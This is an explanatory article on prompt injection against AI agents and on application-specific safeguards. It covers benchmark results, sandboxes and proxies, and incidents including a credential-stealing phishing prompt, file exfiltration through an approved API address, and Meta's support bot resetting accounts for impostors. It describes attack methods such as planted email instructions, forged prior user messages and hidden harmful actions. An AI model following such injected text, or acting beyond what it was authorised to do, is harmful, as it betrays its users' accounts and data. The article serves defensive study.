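# Application-specific safeguards and user notifications against the exploitation of AI agents

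## How are AI agents exploited, and what kinds of safeguard exist?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as opening web pages, running commands or sending messages. People use agents to sort mail, write software, fill in forms and shop. To do this, an agent needs access to its user's accounts and files, and it has to read material that strangers wrote. Attackers exploit this combination through prompt injection. They place instructions in text that will reach the model, and the agent carries them out with the user's access. The attack is indirect when the text comes from a web page, file, email or tool result, and direct when it arrives in the user's own message. Defences include training the model to disregard such text, filters, restricted computing environments, warnings and requests for the user's approval. Many are application-specific safeguards,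 which designers fit to the data, actions and users of one product.

### One hostile email

An agent works in a loop. It reads, decides and acts, then reads the result. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on shopping agents, formalizes this loop. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, such as a page or a screenshot, and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>* = A(*h<sub>t</sub>*). The history *h<sub>t</sub>* = {*x*, *o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o<sub>t</sub>*} contains the user's task *x* and everything the agent has seen and done since.

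For example, a user asks a mail assistant whether anything in the inbox is urgent. The assistant calls a tool to fetch the messages, which adds their full text to the history. One message looks like marketing but contains an instruction telling the assistant to mark the email about the contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The model now has to generate its next action from a history that contains instructions from both the user and a stranger. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, the assistant calls its ordinary "mark as read" tool and summarizes everything else. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that used this scenario, and its results are discussed later.

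Older software can largely avoid this problem by separating commands from data. A database, for example, can accept a command through one channel and the values to store through another, so that a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model receives a single sequence of text. Developers mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the marks weight, but this produces a learned habit rather than a barrier like the database's. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent has no reliable mechanism for treating the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data. The assistant also cannot simply ignore whatever sounds like a request, because mail consists largely of requests and the user wants to hear about them.

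This kind of attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task. When Wang and colleagues ran two browser agents on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both since superseded), attacks aimed at the user succeeded in roughly half of the runs, largely without disrupting the shopping task. A user who checks only that the right item arrived would not notice these attacks.

### Attackers, users and plain mistakes

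Agents also do damage without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, distinguishes among outside attackers, users who direct an agent to do harm through malice or carelessness, and models that take harmful actions nobody asked for.

A defence against one kind of exploitation may do nothing about another. Much of the training against prompt injection teaches a model to side with its user, which doesn't help when the user is the one exploiting the agent. Agents can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested mail assistants on 100 threads in which a colleague asked for an internal job that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the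 threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Once the user had stated that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

The categories also overlap. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was an outsider to the agent, but the instruction came from the user, so a check on whether the user wanted the action could not detect the attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the theft.

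### Where a safeguard can sit

Risk is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the damage it would cause. An assistant that is fooled by one hostile email in a hundred but can only summarise one folder may pose less risk than one that is fooled by one in ten thousand but can send payments. Anthropic observes that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, keeps growing as people grant agents more access.

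Developers can intervene at several points in the loop. The most obvious is the model itself, which they can shape through training and standing instructions. They can also use a filter to scan each email before the model reads it, and remove or flag passages that look like planted commands. Neither measure changes what the mail assistant could do if it went wrong.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. If the user's passwords never enter the sandbox, the agent cannot leak them, whether the cause would have been an attacker, the user or a model error. Permissions work the same way, so a mail assistant with no tool for sending mail cannot forward the inbox to anyone.

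A developer can also place a check between the model's decision and its execution. The check might be a rule that no message goes to an address outside the company, or it might be an automated reviewer. An automated reviewer is a separate model or program that allows a proposed action, blocks it, or holds it for confirmation. Finally, the user can receive a notification, answer a confirmation request, or take over a step such as signing in.

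The safeguards in all these places are either deterministic rules or checks by a model. A deterministic rule gives the same answer however persuasive an email is, but it can be too broad. For example, a rule that lets an agent contact a web domain also lets it use every function the domain offers. A check by a model can take meaning into account, so it can catch things no one thought to write a rule for. But it has a false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through) and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks), and attackers can search for wording that gets past it. Stacking such checks helps to the extent that they miss different attacks. Two checks that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same attacks.

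### How far training gets on its own

Most of these safeguards would be unnecessary if training could make models immune to attack. Dziemian and colleagues organised a large public competition that tested this possibility. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it over three weeks with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and several of the developers whose models were under attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any default filters, so the results describe the models rather than finished products.

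The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or home automation; in 15, it worked on software; and in 8, it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified the user's harmless request, the harmful action the attacker had to provoke, and the one place where the attacker could write, such as a product review or a comment in a file. Participants wrote the text for that place.

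In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it passed two tests. A program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and then a language model checked that the agent's final reply gave the user no hint of it. The organisers cared about concealment because people tend to read the final answer and skip the log of tool calls, which is usually too long to inspect.

Participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks, about 3% of all attempts, and every model was compromised at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Even Opus 4.5 was compromised at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the reported results, which exclude four from a preliminary round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was compromised in all 37. Successful attacks also continued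 at a roughly constant pace, with little sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Attacks also transferred between scenarios and models. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the exchange as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers sampled 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the most resistant model can therefore break the others with little extra effort. Waiting for more capable models also looks like a poor defence, because the correlation between capability and vulnerability was weak (r = −0.31) and, with 13 models, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

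Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on the success of real attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. The bound applies only to single-turn attacks, since the test did not let attackers reply to the agent and try again. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and all of them have newer successors.

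### When the hostile email contains no command

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training cannot eliminate the remaining few percent, at least for an agent that acts alone. Their example is an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if the claim is true, but the email contains no hidden command and its wording is the same either way. A defence that forbids the agent to act on anything it reads in an email will block every genuine refund along with the fraudulent ones.

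The framework comes from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what authority it is shared. An attacker who can falsify any of these can make a forbidden action look appropriate.

Suppose an agent can verify some claims but not others, and two situations look the same to it after all its checking. The action is appropriate in one, but in the other an attacker has forged the context. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, and neither greater intelligence nor more training can lower the sum.

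An agent can lower it with evidence that distinguishes the two states, such as a cryptographic proof of who sent the message, a record in the approvals database or the user's answer to a question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that their theorem does not establish that situations the agent cannot tell apart always exist, since that depends on what a given deployment can verify. The argument applies most strongly to a general assistant that cannot verify the emails it receives, and much less to a company's refund agent that can look up the approval.

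They support the argument by testing two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of business emails they had generated. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause. In one version the clause claimed authority, for instance that company policy had pre-authorised the assistant to send acknowledgments. In the other it was neutral, for instance that an automated confirmation would be fine. They measured how well the detectors' scores separated the two versions using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen authority-claiming email scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. The detectors got 0.43 and 0.59, where random guessing would get 0.5.

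The test shows that a filter that reads only the incoming text cannot judge a claim whose truth depends on information outside that text. It does not show that detectors are useless. The detectors received only the email, but the right answer depended on what the user had asked the assistant to do. When the user had told it to send confirmations, replying was correct for both versions. A careful person given only the email would also struggle. The emails were also designed without the "ignore all instructions" phrasing that such detectors exist to catch. The same tool does much better on familiar attacks: VentureBeat reports that Prompt Guard 2 and a second auditing program together cut successful attacks on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, from 17.6% to 1.75%.

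In the first of the paper's two further experiments relevant to training, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model rewrite hostile emails over up to 15 rounds, in three parallel streams, to attack a mail assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant only to read. The original emails got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases, while the rewritten ones succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by including a forged earlier message from the user. The assistant could not check whether the user had written such a message. A real mail program could check its sent-mail folder, which is a point in favour of building safeguards into the product.

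The other experiment compared an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with SecAlign, a version that Meta researchers had trained to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model wrongly replied to 54% of the authority-claiming emails, and SecAlign wrongly replied to 88%. On a separate set of ordinary injections, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign flagged only 55% of them to the user, compared with 90% for the original. Results from one model and one training method are too little evidence to fault safety training in general, but they do show that training against one pattern of attack can make a model worse in other respects.

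### What developers report for current models

The attack success rates that developers publish have fallen considerably. The Decoder reported that on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5 to 6% for 100 adaptive attempts, also on a Gray Swan benchmark, though possibly a different one.

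Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models' scores were too close to perfect to distinguish between them. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a newer set of 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan collected in 28 new scenarios after the public competition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draws on a set of 1,810 attacks from the same source. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

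| Model | 1 attempt (1,130 attacks) | 15 attempts (1,130 attacks) | 15 attempts (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | – |
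| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both 15-attempt columns with different results, 20.0% and 27.0%, so Astra's 8.5% should not be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. The test conditions also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, with whatever protections those services included. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

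The number of attempts matters more than the headline success rate, though repeated attempts help an attacker less than simple compounding would predict. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time, but the reported figure is 20%. The most likely explanation is that attacks often succeed in some situations and almost never in others. Anthropic found a similar pattern in a coding test that gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, only 0.56% of attempts worked, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. With an added filter on tool results, 0.18% of attempts worked and 4 scenarios broke. The average rate can therefore understate the risk for a company whose product resembles one of the scenarios that broke.

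A model's results also depend on the product it runs in. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a test in which no attack succeeded with Anthropic's full safeguards running, while 3.7% of attempts succeeded without them. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

OpenAI's models do better in its own tests than in Gray Swan's. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks from an automated attacker, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for the GPT-5.6 family, in which indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, making Luna the safest of the three. On the Gray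 Swan attacks in Anthropic's card, Luna is the easiest to break, at more than twice the rate of Sol.

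## Why does each product need its own safeguards?

Companies build many products on one model, and training that makes the model harder to fool helps all of them. But the products differ in what the agent can reach, whose content it reads, what its users can judge and who is likely to attack it. A safeguard that works well in one product may be useless in another, or so disruptive that users switch it off.

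An agent's access determines how much damage a successful attack can do. Anthropic notes in its account of how it contains its agents that a company can deploy a read-only database agent far more widely than one that also writes to a live system. An attacker who controls the read-only agent may get it to disclose records or give wrong answers. If the agent can write, the attacker could also alter or delete records.

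The content an agent reads determines how often it encounters an attack. A mail assistant reads whatever anyone sends it, while an agent that works only from a company's own price list may never see hostile text. Vetting the agent's tools doesn't remove this difference. Anthropic gives the example of a connector that links an agent to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned file into the model's context. A tool that runs on someone else's server can also change after the user has approved it.

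In some products, an attack can also persist across sessions. If a planted instruction is saved in an agent's long-term memory, or in a folder that a scheduled agent reopens each morning, the agent reads it again every time it starts. A product that deletes its files after each session also removes any planted file.

Products also differ in their users' expertise and intentions. A programmer can usually tell a routine command from a destructive one, but most office workers can't. The owner of a mailbox wants the agent to protect it, whereas a stranger talking to a company's support agent may be trying to get into somebody else's account.

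### Three enclosures for three products

When Anthropic published its account in May 2026, it had released three main agent products, each with a different enclosure. The chat service claude.ai can write and run code, Claude Code works on a programmer's own files, and Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work.

| Product | What the enclosure shuts off | What stays exposed | What the user has to judge |
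|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai (running code) | The user's computer and other customers' sessions | Material in the session and any connected services | Nothing about the code |
| Claude Code | The network by default, and changes outside the project folder | The project folder, and other files the agent can read | Commands that need to go beyond the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | Files and programs on the computer outside the shared folders | The shared folders and any connectors the user adds | Which folder to share and which connectors to add |

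Claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. The container uses gVisor, software that stands between a program and the server's operating system. No code runs on the user's machine, so an attack can do little damage there. The agent's abilities are also limited, since it can't access the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. This design mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates its customers from one another, and most of the work before launch was ordinary server security. The container doesn't stop connectors from bringing a hostile document into the conversation.

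A programming agent confined in this way would be little use, because programmers want it to edit their real files and run their real tools. Claude Code therefore runs on the programmer's machine. At launch it could read files freely, but it had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks Anthropic saw that they were paying less attention. Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default. It can do most of its work there without interrupting the user.

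A privileged process outside this sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can cause that process to run a command without restrictions. The designers accept this risk because they expect users to know when a command deserves an exception.

Claude Code also had a weakness that comes from opening other people's projects. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities, three of which let code run before the user agreed to anything. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a newly opened folder, but it read the folder's settings during startup, before asking, and those settings could contain commands. A programmer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could be attacked before the question appeared. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's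 answer before it reads the settings. A chat service that never opens project folders on the user's computer doesn't need this fix.

Claude Cowork also needs files on the user's computer, but its typical user isn't a programmer. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and programs. Code there can access only two folders on the real computer, the one the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine, in the real computer's keychain. Users can make a shared folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders employees share. An agent under an attacker's control could still damage whatever is in the shared folder, so the user's main security decision is which folder to share.

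Anthropic later loosened the design. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside it could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too, and couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent's decision loop outside and kept code execution inside, which it considers to have had minimal effect on security. It also moved out the locally installed programs that connect the agent to things like a database on the same computer. The virtual machine no longer restricts these programs, which Anthropic now treats like any other software a user might install.

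The isolation also created a problem for employers, because the software many companies install on staff computers to detect intrusions can't see inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Why a programmer can approve what an office worker cannot

Anthropic illustrates what approval demands of a user with the command `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which searches the current folder and everything beneath it for files whose names end in ".tmp" and deletes them. Many programmers would recognise this as routine tidying, but would be alarmed if the quotation marks contained only an asterisk, because the command would then delete every file it found. The two versions differ by four characters, and someone who has never used a command line would find both equally mysterious.

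An office worker asked to approve such a command has little to go on except the agent's explanation, and an attacker who has misled the agent may have shaped that explanation too. Refusing would be no better informed and would stop the work, so the worker will probably approve. The company will then have a record of consent from someone who could not evaluate the request. Anthropic concludes that when judging an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a fixed boundary that is always on.

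It also warns against the opposite mistake of creating too much friction for experts. A programmer whose agent can't reach the project's database or install a package will look for a way around the restrictions or stop using the agent.

The division between programmers and office workers is rough, because what matters is whether the person can judge the particular action in front of them. A payroll clerk knows who should receive the salary file, so the clerk can judge "send the salary file to this address?" better than most programmers could. Programmers may also lose some of their advantage, since Anthropic expects agents to write increasingly ambitious commands that are harder to follow. Job titles are still a usable proxy when a company has to pick one design for a whole product.

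### A harmful prompt from the user

Anthropic's phishing exercise shows how a design that relies on the user can fail. The prompt arrived in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and Claude Code gave away an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't measure how often phishing works in general, but it does show that this prompt's success wasn't luck. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's own defences had nothing to flag. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

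A confirmation prompt would have gone to the employee who had just asked for the job to be done. It might have made the employee reconsider if it had plainly named the credentials file and the outside address. But the employee believed the original request had come from a colleague, and so had a reason to approve it.

That left the environment as the layer that could have stopped the theft, and Anthropic's other two products already have the kind of file boundary that was missing. The same model, equally fooled, could not have stolen the credentials through claude.ai, whose container has no access to the user's disk. In Cowork, the agent's code could have read them only if the user had shared the folder that held them.

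After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so any agent that read the thread would see a prompt meant for one employee. The team added a distinctive marker to the text so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Developers who build on newer models still need to pay attention to pasted text. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, covers pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that have changed since Opus 5, and explains how to handle these changes.

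### Data that left through an approved address

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can send traffic only to addresses on an approved list. The list includes Anthropic's own API, the interface through which software sends requests to the company's models, because Cowork can't work without it. Someone outside Anthropic reported a failure in which an ordinary indirect injection, carried by a malicious file in the shared folder, could use this exception to send data out of the virtual machine.

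The file contained hidden instructions and an access key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through the Anthropic API with the attacker's key. All outgoing traffic had to pass through a proxy, a program that checked where each request was going. The API's address was on the list of allowed destinations, so the proxy let the upload through, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

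The environment was the right place for a safeguard here too, and Cowork had one, but it only checked destinations against a list that Anthropic considered safe. The entry that let Cowork send requests to the model also let it upload files to arbitrary customers' accounts, which it did not need to do. Anthropic now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, including ones the product never uses.

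Anthropic fixed the problem by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that machine. A request with an attacker's key now fails even though its destination is approved. The check has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from any other customer's software. A fix like this depends on the details of one product, such as which credentials it issues and where it can observe them.

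Anthropic says the model layer couldn't help in either failure because there was nothing anomalous for it to catch. This is convincing for the phishing exercise but less so for Cowork, where the instructions were hidden in a file. Injection training and filters target exactly this kind of attack, and either might have caught it, though neither was guaranteed to. The stricter proxy blocks this route even if the model follows the instructions.

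### When the user may be the attacker

Claude Code and Cowork both try to protect the person giving them instructions. A customer-service agent works for a company but talks to anyone who contacts it, often about accounts that may not be theirs. If an impostor asks the agent to change the email address on an account, a confirmation prompt won't protect the account's owner, because the impostor will confirm the change and the owner isn't in the conversation.

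This happened to Meta on a large scale in 2026. The company had announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) recounts Meta's promise that the assistant would make it "faster and simpler" for locked-out users to recover their accounts. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* dates the rollout to March 2026. Attackers found that they could ask the assistant to send a password reset to their own email address, and it did.

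Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so the abuse apparently went undetected for about six weeks. Users of the messaging service Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, according to reporting that Engadget cites. Attackers took over the dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House and that of a senior Space Force official. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers also went after short account names, some of which they claimed had a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

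The true number of hijacked accounts could be lower or higher than 20,225. Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and had probably been accessed afterwards. SecurityWeek notes that some of the people who reset these passwords may have been the rightful owners, which would make the true number smaller. Meta says that two-factor authentication would have kept attackers out, but security researchers cited by Engadget said that attackers also took over accounts that had it. If they were right, the count omits those victims. It is also unclear when the abuse ended. A Meta spokesman said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web says that more users reported losing their accounts the following day.

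Meta said the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", in a notice quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The company blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the address given by the person requesting a reset matched the one on the account.

If Meta's explanation is right, a more cautious model might have prevented some of the thefts, but relying on one would have been a mistake. The attackers made the kind of request the assistant was built to handle, without hidden text or elaborate deception, and only the account record could show whether they were entitled to make it. A rule that reset links go only to an address already on record works however persuasive the request is. Meta has since disabled the assistant and removed the code path that let it reset accounts.

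Such a rule makes it harder to help people who really have lost access to their old email address, and they are among those who most need help. The assistant can't easily tell them from an impostor, a problem Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe in their argument about claims an agent can't verify. Additional evidence helps only if it is hard to fake. The assistant reportedly took the user's location into account, but attackers disguised theirs. A company could require stronger proof of identity or send these cases to trained staff. It could also warn the address already on file and delay the change, which would at least involve the real owner.

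Test results for recent models also suggest that resisting outsiders and resisting a dishonest user are different abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injections, but accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. An operator who chose a model for a support desk by its injection score could end up with one that is easier for an impostor to persuade.

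*Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, refused about 82.6% of malicious requests in computer-use tests, a higher rate than either of them. But it was less resistant than both to indirect injections on a Gray Swan benchmark. Even a high refusal rate wouldn't be enough to protect a support desk, because those tests involved openly harmful requests such as surveillance and unauthorised data collection, while a request to change an email address looks harmless.

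### The same model in different products

A model's vulnerability to prompt injection can depend heavily on the product around it. In February 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in several settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed every time over 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model used extended reasoning and operated a graphical interface by looking at a screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

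The last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that there were few scenarios and that the exact figures deserve little weight. But the gap between the two settings is too wide for the small number of scenarios alone to explain. One plausible reason is that a coding agent receives files and tool results as separate, labelled pieces of text, whereas a screenshot mixes the user's program, a website's buttons and an attacker's message in one picture.

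The perfect score in coding did not last into the July results, in which an automated attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. The tests had probably become harder, since Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browsing scenarios. A developer who had concluded from the February results that coding agents were safe and agents that look at screens were not would have been poorly prepared for the July results.

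Graphical interfaces are a recurring weakness, but not a universal one. According to Help Net Security, most of Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on the Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use. In Anthropic's own tests with adaptive attackers, though, the model resisted attacks about as well as the company's strongest models in both coding and computer use. Most of these tests left out the safeguards that run in finished products. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised, attacks succeeded more often against agents calling tools than against agents operating a screen.

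Developers often can't find published injection test results for the kind of product they are building. VentureBeat compared the documents available around the end of May 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI reported one, for connectors, and Meta reported one, for general agent tasks. Google had published none. OpenAI has since released more results, but a company that builds a support agent or an accounting agent will still have to test its own.

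### What products can share

One objection to designing safeguards for each product is that it takes work, and each new design can introduce mistakes. In Anthropic's products, standard components such as the virtual machine software and gVisor held up, but the proxy the company wrote itself failed. Anthropic warns other developers about custom components for this reason. Meta's bug was also in code it had written itself.

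Products with different rules can still use the same established sandboxes and virtual machines, which can enforce one set of limits for a programmer and another for an office worker. Anthropic routes tool calls in both Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that enforce network and file rules and can inspect results before the model reads them. The inspection can use a small, fast model, so each product doesn't need its own expensive one. Anthropic has also released the code of Claude Code's sandbox so outsiders can audit it. A flaw in a shared component affects every product that uses it, but more people have reason to look for such flaws.

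Some safeguards also carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic tested an improved set of protections for browser agents on four models, using an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model only | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
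| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

With the improved safeguards, the weakest of the four models did better than the strongest did without them. A developer who replaces the model every few months can therefore expect some of the work on safeguards to remain useful. But all the tests involved browsing, so they don't show that the same safeguards would work at a support desk. The older safeguards also did little for any of the models, so a shared safeguard can be weak for every model that uses it.

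Each product's developer still has to decide what to allow. A programming agent needs access to a site for sharing code, but a support agent doesn't, and an attacker could use the site to receive stolen data. Giving both agents the same list of approved addresses would repeat the mistake Anthropic made with Cowork, because the list would allow functions that one of the products doesn't need. The developer also has to decide which folders the agent can open, which actions its users can judge, and when the agent can accept a user's claim without checking it. These decisions require knowledge of the product but don't always take much code to implement. For example, the check missing from Meta's account recovery was a comparison of two email addresses.

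## How are agents that browse the web and handle mail protected?

Web browsers and mail programs had strong security rules long before AI agents, but some of those rules don't restrain an agent that reads strangers' text while signed in to the user's accounts. Google has described in some detail how it tries to address this problem in Chrome, its Workspace office programs and its Gemini assistant, but it has published almost nothing on how often its protections fail.

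### The rule that keeps websites apart

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, stops one website open in a browser from reading or changing another. A page's origin is its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number, so the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site have different origins. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that a script on page *w<sub>k</sub>* may read data belonging to page *w<sub>s</sub>* only when *o*(*w<sub>k</sub>*) = *o*(*w<sub>s</sub>*), where *o*(*w*) is the origin of page *w*. The policy lets a person keep a bank's site open in one tab and a dubious site in another without the dubious site reading the account balance.

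The same-origin policy restricts scripts. Users can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, on the assumption that they intend to. An agent moves data the way a user does. It reads one page, keeps the text in its history, and later types on a page from a different origin. No script crosses the boundary, so the browser does not block the transfer. If hostile text on the second page persuades the agent to enter what it saw on the first, the attacker gets data that no script on that page could have read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that in such a browser the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

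The two origins can also appear on the same page, because many pages contain frames that display material from other sites, such as advertisements. An ad on a webmail page normally can't read the mail around it, but an agent summarising the page may see both. A hostile page that displays a bank's site in a frame is less of a threat, because browsers and sensitive sites now restrict what such a frame can show.

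### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with agents in January and February 2026. They built harmless test sites on separate domains and used a fixed set of prompts to find out what each agent would read, what it would do on a page, and what it remembered from earlier pages. They tested OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate pages for the user.

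| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
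| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | Only by switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

When an agent didn't do something, the tests often couldn't show whether the browser had withheld the ability or the model had declined to use it. The difference matters because a more persuasive attack might overcome a refusal but can't extract text the agent never received. Firefox was the clearest example of a browser limiting what its agent could read. The agent received only the text that a "Summarize page" button sent it, and that text excluded the contents of every frame.

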